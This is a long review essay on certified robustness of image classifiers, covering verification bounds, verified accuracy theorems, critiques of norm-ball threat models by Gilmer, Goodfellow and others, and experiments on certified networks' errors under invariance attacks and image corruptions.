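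The improvement used to require a lot of memory, because the memory that standard solvers need grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons. Dathathri and colleagues reduced this to linear growth. On one MNIST network not trained for verification, they achieved 88% verified accuracy, compared with 1% for linear relaxations. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) later combined semidefinite reasoning with fast bound propagation. For l2 balls, its bounds can be tighter than those of ordinary propagation by a factor of up to √n, where n is the number of inputs.

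Some certificates are weaker than a strict proof. Randomised smoothing, which Cullen and colleagues discuss, classifies many copies of an input with random noise added and takes the most common answer. The certified radius grows with that answer's lead over the others. But the guarantee holds only with high probability, typically at least 99.9%, and it applies to the most common answer under noise rather than the original network's answer.

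### What the proof covers

All these methods try to prove that no input in the ball receives a different class. Better bounds let a verifier prove this for more inputs and larger radii, but they don't strengthen the conclusion itself.

A certificate applies only around one input, and no classifier that predicts more than one class can be locally robust everywhere. If an input classified as A is changed into one classified as B in steps smaller than ε, the prediction has to change at some step, and a certificate of radius ε at that point would be false. Some methods deal with this by limiting how fast the scores can change with the input (a Lipschitz bound) and letting the classifier decline to answer near the boundary. Cullen and colleagues describe the result as a global guarantee, though it guarantees only that answers agree: any two inputs within ε of each other get the same class, unless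 the classifier declines to answer for at least one of them.

For instance, if every point in the box, including (0.6, 0.4), really belongs to A, the certificate shows that the network misclassifies all of them.

A less obvious problem is that a certificate can guarantee an error when the true boundary runs through the ball. Suppose B is the right answer only when x<sub>2</sub> is above 0.35. The network is then right about (0.6, 0.4), but the certificate proves that it also answers B at (0.6, 0.32), where the right answer is A. A less robust network might be better here. Certificates are therefore useful only if the budget is small enough for the true label to stay constant within the ball, which a verifier cannot check.

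The guarantee also depends on the norm. Cullen and colleagues calculate how little of it carries over to attacks bounded in a different norm. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, an l2 certificate of radius 1 rules out l-infinity attacks only up to 1/√784, or about 0.036 per pixel. The certificate would not cover an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.1.

### What verified accuracy proves

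Mangal and colleagues set out precisely what verified accuracy, as an average over many inputs, implies. Suppose inputs come from a distribution D, and an adversary may add any change of size up to ε to each one. The adversary can choose each change after seeing the input, and can choose at random. Call the distribution of altered inputs D′. The theorem states that, for every such adversary,

$$\text{verified accuracy on } D\;\le\;\text{accuracy on } D'.$$

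The theorem assumes that the true label is constant in the ball around every input that D can produce. This implies its other assumption, that inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart, because a point midway between two closer inputs would need both labels. Mangal and colleagues consider these assumptions mild and cite evidence that the classes in standard datasets are well separated.

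The proof is short. Take an input that counts towards verified accuracy. The model classifies it correctly and has a certificate, so its prediction stays the same after any allowed change. The true label stays the same too, by assumption, so the model is still right about the altered input. Inputs that don't count towards verified accuracy can only add to accuracy under attack. Averaging over D gives the result. (The paper prints the theorem with a strict inequality, but the proof supports only "at most": a model with 100% verified accuracy also has 100% accuracy under attack.)

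The theorem extends the protection against unknown attacks from single pictures to a whole distribution of them, but only on average. An attacker who can choose which picture to alter may pick one that has no certificate, and the theorem does not protect against that.

No one knows the average over D exactly either. Researchers estimate it from a test set, and Mangal and colleagues point to standard statistical results for the size of the error. With 10,000 independent test images, the chance that the estimate is more than about 1.2 percentage points too high is at most 5%. This assumes that the test images come from the distribution the model will face in use, which is much the same assumption that Dvijotham and colleagues had criticised in ordinary testing. Their proofs remove the assumption inside each ball, but the balls are still centred on a sample of test images.

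That matters a great deal for rare failures, which were the DeepMind group's most compelling reason for the work. If a model classified all 10,000 test images correctly and a verifier certified every one, this would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 new inputs lack a correct, certified answer. A system that makes a million decisions a day could still make up to 300 mistakes daily. Ordinary testing would need just as many images to establish the same limit for unaltered inputs. The certificates add protection against small changes to each input, but they don't help find a disaster that begins with an input unlike any in the test set.

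### Certified wrong answers and "security theater"

Operators can also use certificates while a system is running. A verifier checks each input as it arrives, and the system answers only if the check succeeds. Otherwise it rejects the input or passes it to a person. The check has to be fast, but Mangal and colleagues report that leading methods could take up to five minutes per input on a small network trained without verification in mind. They recommend Lipschitz bounds instead. The first method of Raghunathan and colleagues would also be quick enough. It uses the network's weights to compute a constant for each pair of classes. To check a new picture, the verifier then only has to compare that constant, scaled by the budget, with the margin between the scores.

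In this setting nobody knows the true label or has the original picture to compare with the one that arrived, so the criticism by Cullen and colleagues applies. They argue that a certificate gives a safe distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, which researchers too often describe as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the incoming picture is already adversarial, the nearest different prediction may be the correct one. Experiments have produced certified wrong labels. Cullen and colleagues conclude that today's guarantees may provide "more security theater than actual security".

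This can happen in the small network. Suppose the true class of (0.6, 0.4) is B, and an attacker changes the input to (0.6, 0.1). The scores become 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, so the network now predicts A. An operator who checks the new input with a budget of 0.1 will find that no input in the ball changes the prediction, so the wrong answer receives a sound certificate.

But the attacker had to change x<sub>2</sub> by 0.3, three times the budget the operator was checking. This cannot happen if attackers really are limited to 0.1. Suppose an input x has a certificate of radius ε, and the original x<sub>0</sub> lies within ε of x. Then x<sub>0</sub> is in the certified ball around x and receives the same prediction, so the attack has not changed the model's answer. Mangal and colleagues prove this as a second theorem, which they state as "x is not an adversarial example". Their proof shows the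 slightly narrower result that the model would have given the original the same answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

If the true label, like the model's prediction, is constant in the ball, a certified answer can be wrong only when the model would have been wrong about the untouched input. So if an operator ran Raghunathan and colleagues' first MNIST network with such a check, no attack within the budget could raise the share of answers that were both certified and wrong above the network's clean error of about 4.2%. The charge that certificates are theatre is therefore mistaken for an operator whose attackers stay within the budget.

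Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction will stay constant if the attacker is known to stay inside the certified ball, but object that it may still be incorrect and that someone may still have tampered with the input. Both points are true, but an operator who only wants the right answer has little reason to worry about tampering that leaves the answer unchanged. It is more serious if the model was wrong to begin with, but that can happen without an attacker, and the operator can estimate how often it does by ordinary testing.

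The attacker can still stop the system from answering. If the attacker changes (0.6, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.3), the network still correctly predicts B, but the new input is only 0.05 from a tie between A and B, so the check at 0.1 fails and the system withholds a correct answer. The original input would have to be robust within 0.2, twice the attacker's budget, to guarantee a certified answer under attack, but its exact radius is only 0.15. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can exploit failed checks to make a system less useful. This might be a nuisance in a spam filter, but a car must still act when it receives no answer about a road sign.

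The two groups also disagree about what a failed check shows. Cullen and colleagues maintain that the absence of a certificate may be the only reliable, actionable information such methods currently provide. Mangal and colleagues hold that a failed check guarantees nothing, and they seem to be right. Interval bounds failed to certify (0.6, 0.4) at a budget of 0.1 even though the network was robust there and nobody had altered the input. A missing certificate may still be a sensible reason to have a person review the input, since attacked inputs may tend to lie close to a decision boundary, but Cullen and colleagues themselves call that tendency a heuristic without theoretical support.

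The criticism is much stronger when the budget assumption is in doubt. The altered input (0.6, 0.1) gets the same certificate as an unaltered input with the same values, so the operator cannot tell from the certificate that someone broke the assumption. Confidence that attackers stay within the budget has to come from knowing what they can do and what they want, which the proof does not show. Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help an attacker who sees them, because they reveal where not to search. An attacker confined to the certified ball gains nothing from this, since every input in the ball gets the same prediction, but it could save time for one who can go further. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

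Whether operators would be misled depends on how people interpret certificates, but Cullen and colleagues support their answer mainly by reasoning about words such as "guarantee" and "certified". They call for research on how the presentation of certificates affects users' expectations. An operator who sees only the word "certified" may well assume too much. Adding the norm, the radius and the clean error rate would give the operator enough information to draw the narrower conclusion.

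## Whether small perturbations match real attacks

A certificate protects an operator only against attackers who keep their perturbations within the certified bound, so its value for security depends on whether real attackers have any reason to do so. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that they mostly have none. Goodfellow, one of the five authors, had helped introduce the norm ball as a way of scoring classifiers.

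Gilmer and colleagues aimed this criticism only at papers that claim a security benefit from resisting small changes. They exempted older work on spam, malware and network intrusion, which had modelled real attackers more closely. They also exempted studies of small perturbations with other aims, such as better generalisation. The objection therefore applies mainly to the concern about malicious inputs, which was the main motive in DeepMind's technical papers of 2018.

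### What an attacker is free to do

A threat model specifies an attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Gilmer and colleagues concentrated on the abilities, which they call the action space. They distinguished five action spaces by whether the attacker chooses the starting input and what the finished input has to preserve.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
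| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any change that keeps its content | Pirates stream a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | A banned visitor in disguise passes a face-recognition camera and guards |
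| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Attackers often don't care whether their changes are subtle. People who pirate boxing matches have to fool a program that compares their stream with the original, but their viewers want to see the fight and will tolerate a cropped picture or a wide border. Pirates therefore crop the video or film a television screen, and some have hidden whole films inside 360-degree videos. Spammers often compose an image from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with. Malware authors only need the program to run, and they already encrypt the harmful part and vary the code that decrypts it.

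Some of these examples have stronger evidence than others. Piracy, spam and malware are everyday crimes, and others had already demonstrated attacks on the iPhone X's face recognition, but the disguised visitor is hypothetical. Gilmer and colleagues called their scenarios sketches and did not claim to know all the relevant facts about the systems they mention.

Five researchers looked for a real product or service whose attacker would have to make undetectable changes. They found no compelling case, though they could have missed one. Subtlety often helps an attacker, since an unnoticed attack can go on for longer and is easier to deny. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change can usually make a visible one or start from a different input. The attacks that Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026, in which slightly altered pictures misled commercial models, may come closer to requiring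 undetectable changes, because a person might look at the picture and also trust the model's answer. Even then, the picture would only have to look ordinary, since that person has no original to compare it with.

### The rules in the defence papers

Gilmer and colleagues surveyed well over fifty recent defence papers, including the one that presented the first certificates of Raghunathan and colleagues. The papers used nearly the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random image from the data and may change it by up to ε in some norm. Gilmer and colleagues knew of no applied work that both used these rules to secure a real system and modelled the threats to it.

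The most common motivating example in this literature was an attack on a stop sign. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash at a particular junction could subtly alter the sign, but computing the alteration takes expertise, and it may not work on the car's own model or in different light. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions that need one have none, so the car's designers have to make it safe when it sees no sign. A car that can do this is already fairly safe against an attack that hides the sign from its classifier. It might still obey a false sign, but an attacker can make one without a subtle alteration, by covering the real sign with a picture of another. False signs also appear without an attacker, since some pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them.

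Other attack scenarios had similar problems. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets could compute an adversarial number plate, but a misread plate would probably go to a human reviewer. A clear spray that overexposes the photograph would defeat the reviewer too. An altered cheque that makes a cash machine read a larger amount will look wrong to the bank teller who checks it, so ordinary forgery may work better. In each case, Gilmer and colleagues asked whether someone with the stated goal would choose a small perturbation over easier methods, and they usually concluded that the person would not.

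Norm balls are also a poor model of which changes people fail to notice. If an MNIST image shows a white vertical stroke, 20 pixels tall and two wide, on a black background, moving the stroke one pixel sideways turns 20 pixels from black to white and another 20 from white to black. A person would hardly see the difference, but the change is 1 under l-infinity, the largest possible, and √40, or about 6.3, under l2. The 4 and the 9 that Goodfellow compared were 2.83 apart under l2, so a bound large enough to allow the shift could also allow one digit to be turned into another. No other l2 bound would fix this, because images at the same l2 distance from an original can look almost identical to it or badly distorted.

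Gilmer and colleagues tried a visible attack on the strongest MNIST defence of the time, an adversarially trained network that nobody had broken within an l-infinity budget of 0.3. They let the attacker change the background freely but left the digit and a narrow margin around it untouched. The network's accuracy fell to zero. They also drew a line at a random angle across the image, which requires no knowledge of the network, and half the time this caused an error within about six tries. Proving the network robust within 0.3 would not have prevented these errors, because both attacks changed the images by far more than that.

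An even simpler attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, is to submit ordinary, unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. People did something like this for fun with Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, and posted its mistakes about a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. Many defences, including Raghunathan and colleagues' certified one, increased the error rate on ordinary images and so made this attack slightly easier. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that people should assume such an increase makes a system less secure.

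The paper records that Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point. He thought the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and whether they also fool other models. A standard gradient attack reaches only a tiny share of all possible inputs, but it finds an error there almost every time. He proposed weighing ordinary accuracy against robustness according to how often the system will face an attacker. In his example, one defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers who followed the norm-ball rules were present at least 7.1% of the time. This seems a better rule than always minimising ordinary error, and it could justify a certified model with somewhat lower accuracy. But the operator would need evidence that such attackers exist, which the defence papers lacked.

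### A contest without a perturbation budget

Two months later, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with more realistic rules. Goodfellow was again a coauthor, as was Paul Christiano of OpenAI. Defenders would submit a classifier that labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. Attackers would receive its full code and weights and could submit any picture. They would win if every human judge agreed that the picture plainly showed one of the two and the classifier confidently labeled it as the other.

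Using human judges meant giving up the labels that norm balls provide automatically, but it let the challenge accept arbitrary images, as Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* explained. To stop defenders from abstaining on everything, the rules required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures. The first defence to survive 90 days of attacks with prizes on offer would win half the prize pool. A single confident mistake would break a defence, a standard that verified accuracy below 100% does not come close to meeting.

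Before the main contest, Brown and colleagues ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. Two made small changes to pixels, and the third rotated and shifted the image. They meant the warm-up only as a first check, because they expected many entries to do well against these attacks and fail against others. The contest's project page, also titled *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists the results, measured at 80% coverage. An ordinary network got 92.2% of the rotated and shifted images right but only 1.6% and 4.0% under the two pixel attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on all three. Qin belonged to DeepMind's verification group, and the code is in DeepMind's public repository. The entry's name, LLR_ADV_TRAIN, suggests it used adversarial training rather than a certificate.

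The main contest seems never to have opened, so nobody found out whether Qin and Uesato's model could survive attackers who were free to choose their own pictures. Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* reproduces the project page with a status note from April 2020, in which the organisers said they were checking Qin's entry and preparing to launch. The project page still has the same note. Good First Issue's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* lists the code and dates the last change to September 2020.

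*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), by researchers from Alibaba, Tsinghua University and elsewhere, describes a later competition that also allowed unrestricted attacks, because real attackers don't have to keep their changes small or invisible. But that competition was about producing attacks. The earlier prize for a classifier that makes no confident mistakes was more relevant to safety, and it went unclaimed.

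### Goodfellow's moving target

Goodfellow (2019) argued in *A Research Agenda* that verified accuracy assumes an attacker's starting inputs are independent random draws, whereas a real attacker can look for one mistake and then repeat it. A better definition of similar images would not solve this problem.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier gets 2% of ordinary pictures wrong and an attacker may submit 10,000. On average, the attacker needs about 50 tries to find a mistake and can then resubmit the same picture for the rest, so the error rate is about 99.5%. In general, with an ordinary error rate r and m attempts, the error rate under attack is roughly

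$$1-\frac{1}{rm}.$$

To keep this below 5% over 10,000 attempts, the classifier could make only about one error in 10,000 ordinary pictures. Goodfellow doubted that classifiers could achieve this on many tasks, because some inputs are inherently ambiguous. He applied the same criticism to certified defences, including those of Raghunathan and Dvijotham, because they too produce a fixed model that makes some errors. He still thought certified defences were useful for resisting changes in the distribution of inputs.

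How well an average like verified accuracy measures security depends on the application. It works well for a camera at a guarded gate, where someone trying different disguises risks arrest at each attempt, so the share of people whom a disguise would get past the camera is meaningful. A disguise is not a small perturbation, though. Someone who wants to get a fake video past a detector can upload hundreds of versions from anonymous accounts at no risk, and needs only one to succeed.

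Goodfellow called any fixed model a "sitting duck" and proposed models that keep changing while in use. His simplest example stores every input and gives no answer when one is repeated. This defeats exact repetition, but it would also block a legitimate e-mail that two people received, and an attacker could evade it by adding a little noise. A certificate could even make evasion easier. If the classifier misclassifies a picture and that answer is certified, every variant within the budget gets the same wrong answer, so the attacker has a huge number of new inputs that are sure to work.

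Goodfellow's agenda contained no experiments, and he presented the memory defence only to show that a changing model can do better than a fixed one. Work on certificates does not appear to have taken up the suggestion. Four years later, Mangal and colleagues set out two guarantees, both for a model whose weights stay the same after training. A model that keeps learning would also be harder to certify, because each update can invalidate the previous proof.

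### The defence of norm balls

Mangal and colleagues answered the critics in 2023. They acknowledged that few practitioners had adopted certified defences and that the practical effect of the research was unclear. They also stated a stronger form of the objection to norm balls, that the assumed attacker is both too weak, because real attackers can make larger changes, and too strong, because few can set every pixel that reaches the model.

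Their main reply is that resisting small perturbations is a minimal requirement for using a model where security is critical. This is sound for many systems. Someone pirating a boxing match can make any change that leaves the fight watchable, including changes too small to see. If those changes defeat the copyright filter, the filter isn't secure against the pirate. The same holds for any attacker who controls the digital input and has more freedom than the norm ball allows. The argument is less clear for road signs, because someone painting a sign cannot set the individual pixels in a car's camera. The requirement also applies only to the classifier, and a car that stops safely without recognising the sign may not need a classifier that meets it.

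Even where robustness to small perturbations is necessary, achieving it may help very little. A pirate who can no longer use invisible changes will crop the picture instead, which was already easier. Goodfellow made a similar point about his own proposal: he suspected that a defence needs several components to work, so adding one may bring no measurable benefit until the others are in place. Resisting crops, random lines and ordinary noise is also necessary, and Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to start there because unskilled attackers already use such methods. The need for robustness to small perturbations is therefore a weak reason to work on it first.

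A large research effort has produced real technical gains in certification, but the perturbations covered are tiny. Mangal and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 8,000 papers on adversarial robustness by 2024, though that count includes attacks and much other work unrelated to certificates. They report that the best verified accuracy on benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 rose by over 50% within a few years, and that certification became possible on ImageNet. The comparison they use to show this progress allows perturbations with an l2 norm of up to 36/255, or about 0.14. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an attacker who spreads the perturbation evenly can change each value by only 0.0025, less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

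The field has also not met the minimal requirement of robustness to norm-bounded perturbations. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) describes this as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade, and warns that research on attacks against language models may waste another decade because the new problems are harder to define, solve and measure. That difficulty could support starting with a simple, well-defined problem, but a great deal of work on the simple problem has not produced the secure foundation that would justify calling it a first step.

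Mangal and colleagues also argue that nobody can formally specify when two images mean the same thing. A second neural network could measure similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, which would make any proof that relies on the second one worthless. Gilmer and colleagues agreed that no obvious function can tell whether a change preserves content, but they proposed training a model against some families of changes and testing it on others it had not seen. Brown and colleagues used human judges. Neither method gives a proof, so Mangal and colleagues are right that giving up norm balls usually means giving up guarantees. That explains why researchers chose norm balls, but it doesn't show that the guarantees cover the changes that matter for safety.

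Some changes that lie outside a pixel ball can be described with a few numbers. A rotation depends on one number, the angle, and a shift depends on two. A verifier can consider every rotation up to, say, ten degrees and every shift up to two pixels, instead of limiting the change to each pixel. The one-pixel shift that was large under every pixel norm is then a small change in one parameter. This is the best answer to the charge that norm balls were a dead end, because it keeps the idea of a bounded set but defines the set by changes closer to those in the physical world. It works only for changes that someone has anticipated and can describe with a few numbers. A bag over the sign has no such parameters, and attackers keep inventing new methods.

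The last argument in defence of certificates is that proof ends the contest between attackers and defenders, and this argument has held up well. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports that methodological flaws still often undermine evaluations of attacks, while the EU's AI Act is introducing robustness requirements for high-risk systems. A regulator who has only the results of attacks might approve a fragile model, and a sound certificate prevents that error. But the certificate covers only the perturbations that researchers chose to define, so it would not have stopped the random lines.

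Certified classifiers may also be less accurate. Mangal and colleagues reply that if different classes are far enough apart, some function is perfectly accurate, robust and easy to certify, but they admit that it may be hard to learn. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still describes a fundamental trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance in adversarial training. The operator of the stop-sign classifier has to choose among existing models, and fewer errors on ordinary signs may matter more than a guarantee against invisible changes.

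Norm-ball certification has a weak justification as a security measure, except in systems whose attackers really are limited to small perturbations. Gilmer and colleagues suggested presenting research on such perturbations as a contribution to machine learning instead, and Goodfellow added that it could be useful basic research with later consequences for security. DeepMind's description of small perturbations as a testbed fits this suggestion much better than the opening paragraphs of its papers do.

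### The debate among people worried about advanced AI

The objection also reached online forums on AI safety. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a post about the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, asked why so many people had worked on the problem if it had so little practical use. It suggested that the problem is popular because a short equation defines it, working on it takes no expert knowledge of an application, and the results are fun to read, since a tiny change produces an absurd mistake. This is speculation, but Gilmer and colleagues also thought that clear, measurable rules had encouraged follow-up work.

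Forum contributors also disagreed about whether the research helps with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. One benefit was that adversarial examples had interested more machine-learning researchers in the subject. Some funders saw a more direct connection. Open Philanthropy recommended $265,000 over three years for Cihang Xie's research at UC Santa Cruz on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". Gilmer and colleagues quoted security claims from defence papers, including one Xie co-wrote, as examples of weak motivation.

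The main link between adversarial robustness and alignment was Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target. Gilmer and colleagues called adversarial robustness an instance of it. Sceptics on the forums objected that no attacker chooses the input in the alignment problem. The system itself looks for the action that scores highest on its objective, and may find a bad one that scores well.

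The two problems are more alike than this objection implies. In both, an optimiser searches for inputs on which a learned model is wrong, and the result is much the same whether the optimiser is an attacker or the system itself. But this similarity is a much stronger reason to work on robustness in general than to focus on norm balls. A cleaning robot that searches for the action its learned measure of cleanliness rates highest can consider actions very unlike any in its training data, and a proof about small changes to familiar inputs would not cover them.

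## Experiments on robust and certified models outside the norm ball

Robustness to small pixel changes could still help with safety if it also made networks more accurate on images that no proof covers, such as foggy scenes or unfamiliar photographs. Several groups tested whether it does, mostly between 2019 and 2021, using image classifiers, most of them small by current standards. Many of these networks were adversarially trained rather than certified, and any benefit that comes from adversarial training alone is not a reason to compute proofs.

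### Digits that change while the answer stays the same

Most research on adversarial examples studies meaningless changes to an input that change a network's answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, studied the opposite mistake, in which the digit in a picture changes but the network's answer doesn't. They described a classifier that rounds every pixel to 0 (black) or 1 (white) before classifying the digit. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so this classifier resists l-infinity changes of almost 0.5. But if someone adds the missing strokes of a 4 to a 1 in a grey of 0.49, a person sees a 4 and the classifier still outputs 1.

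*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiment to a certified network. For each of 100 random MNIST digits, a program searched for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then changed the original to look more like that image, within an l-infinity limit of 0.3 or 0.4. Another version of the program changed as few pixels as it could, about 26 on average when it succeeded. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

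Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. They agreed unanimously on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so careless labelling can explain little of the change in labels on altered digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label. At a budget of 0.3, the program succeeded for 21% of digits and the researcher for 26%. At 0.4, the program succeeded for 37% and the researcher for 88%. The version that changed few pixels succeeded for 55%.

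Tramèr's group then gave the relabelled pictures to several networks and counted how often each one agreed with the new human label:

| Change to the digit | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained (l-infinity, 0.3) | Binary-ABS, another robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | 51% | 16% | 8% |

By the usual scoring, the adversarially trained network is excellent. It keeps 92% accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.3, but that score treats the original label as correct for every altered picture. On the pictures that people had relabelled within the same budget, the network never agreed with them. (Its other two results involve changes it was not trained to resist.)

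The certified network was trained with CROWN-IBP, which builds on interval bound propagation, and had a verified accuracy of 87% on MNIST at a budget of 0.4. On the program's 100 pictures at that budget, successful or not, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. People had relabelled 37 of the 100, so a network that almost always kept its first answer would be expected to agree with them about that often. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

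The proof was correct. Mangal and colleagues state the theorem that makes verified accuracy a lower bound on accuracy under attack. It assumes that the true label is constant throughout the ball. At a radius of 0.4, this is false for many digits, so the 87% verified accuracy isn't a lower bound on the network's accuracy under attack.

As in the earlier two-input example, a certified model must make errors once the certificate's radius is large enough to include pictures that people would label differently. A smaller radius avoids this but leaves out harmless changes that happen to be large under the norm, such as moving a stroke one pixel sideways. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a measure of distance that avoids both problems is as hard as solving the classification task itself. If any two pictures of the same digit were closer together under some measure than either was to a picture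 of another digit, one labelled example of each digit would be enough to classify every new picture correctly, by finding the nearest example.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a network this insensitive to changes in the image can still do well on test images because MNIST contains only tidy, centred digits, so crude features predict the label better than they would in general. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and changes of 0.4 per pixel barely affect how well it works. Training with rotated and shifted digits made such features less useful and brought the networks closer to human judgement, but networks trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

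There is strong evidence that certified networks can be badly wrong inside their own certified region, but it is less clear how much robust training makes ordinary mistakes worse. In the 2019 experiment, the ordinary network also agreed with people on none of the relabelled l-infinity pictures, and it did slightly worse than the adversarially trained network on the pictures with few changed pixels (54% against 56%). The ordinary network in the 2020 experiment did much better, but the comparison at 0.3 rests on only about twenty pictures. Tramèr and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from a series of otherwise identical networks trained with budgets from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often, and a budget of 0.2 was enough to make a network worse than an undefended one on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

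All these measurements are on MNIST, which the researchers chose because it was the only image task on which anyone could make networks robust to large perturbations. A common budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, whereas Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled human labellers. Forced errors are therefore probably uncommon at the budgets verifiers can handle on colour images, but they would become more of a problem if certification reached larger budgets.

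### Wrong answers with strong certificates

An attacker who isn't confined to the certified ball can look for images that are both misclassified and easy to certify. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) did this with smooth changes that are large under the usual norms, mostly making areas of an image lighter or darker. In one example, an altered photograph of a black swan still looks like one, but the classifier labels it a hook and certifies that label with a large radius.

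The first attack targeted randomised smoothing, in which the certified radius grows as the network classifies noisy copies of an image more consistently. On CIFAR-10, the less restricted version of the attack found a certified wrong answer for every test image on which the classifier had not abstained. These wrong answers also had larger certified radii than the classifier's answers on natural images. At a noise level of 0.5, for instance, the average radius was 0.65 for attacked images and 0.47 for natural ones.

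The results on ImageNet were weaker. At the lowest noise level, the attacked and natural pictures had almost equal average radii (0.31 and 0.30), but at the highest, the attacked pictures averaged 0.64 and the natural ones 1.04. To save computation, Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, whose certificates are strict proofs. The table compares how often attacked images received a certified wrong label with how often natural images received a certified correct label, averaged over eight or nine networks.

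| Budget and networks | Attacked pictures: wrong and certified | Natural pictures: right and certified |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255, small | 46% | 42% |
| 2/255, large | 50% | 46% |
| 8/255, small | 33% | 28% |
| 8/255, large | 33% | 29% |

(These percentages follow from the error rates in the paper's results table. Its text gives a much lower figure for attacks at 2/255, about 15%, which doesn't fit the table.)

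The certificates are still true, because the attack moved each picture further than the budget and a certificate does not guarantee that the label is correct. But an operator might reasonably have hoped that certified predictions would be more likely to be correct. Mangal and colleagues cite work in which networks were more accurate on inputs where they were locally robust. That pattern can hold for ordinary inputs and fail completely once someone searches for exceptions. On CIFAR-10, requiring a larger radius would not fix this, because it would tend to reject natural pictures before attacked ones.

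It is less certain how natural the altered pictures look. Ghiasi and colleagues penalised rough textures and strong colour shifts, but they support the claim that the pictures look natural with printed examples rather than human labels like those in the digit experiments. A person checking the pictures might notice if some looked strange, but an automatic system would have only the label and the certificate.

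### Fog, frost and noise

Another concern behind verification was natural changes to inputs, such as fog, which occur without an attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich made corrupted copies of standard test sets, called CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. These include noise, blur, simulated weather and digital effects such as heavy JPEG compression.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether adversarial training helps with corrupted images. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) cites earlier results in which networks trained against l-infinity attacks did better than a standard network on CIFAR-10-C. In *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021), a network trained against l2 attacks had a mean error of 17.42% on corrupted images, which the paper considers highly resistant.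 The paper's own method, which trains on a wider range of harmful distortions, did better. But *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that training against l-infinity attacks could greatly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, and that adversarially trained networks also did worse on a corrupted version of MNIST.

The data set probably explains some of this disagreement, since the favourable results are on CIFAR-10. The experiments largely agree on which corruptions robust models handle badly, although this doesn't show in averages over many corruptions. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) found that adversarial training helped with many corruptions but significantly worsened performance on fog and low contrast, and the 2020 experiments found the largest losses on the same two. Both corruptions change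 the whole picture smoothly and by a lot. Halving the contrast around mid-grey moves a white pixel from 1 to 0.75, a change of about eight times the 8/255 budget. A model that improves on average could therefore still do worse in a car that has to drive in fog.

Certified networks have a similar weakness. In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) applied randomised smoothing to corrupted pictures and measured the average certified radius, counting the radius as zero when the answer was wrong. They compared networks trained on pictures with random noise, the standard training for smoothing, to networks trained with their own method, FourierMix, and a penalty for inconsistent answers. FourierMix adds a wider variety of altered pictures to the training data.

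| Average certified radius (l2) | Clean | Noise, pixelation, JPEG | Blur and distortion | Weather, brightness, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise training | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| CIFAR-10, FourierMix | 0.535 | 0.521 | 0.473 | 0.384 |
| ImageNet, noise training | 0.600 | 0.385 | 0.228 | 0.155 |
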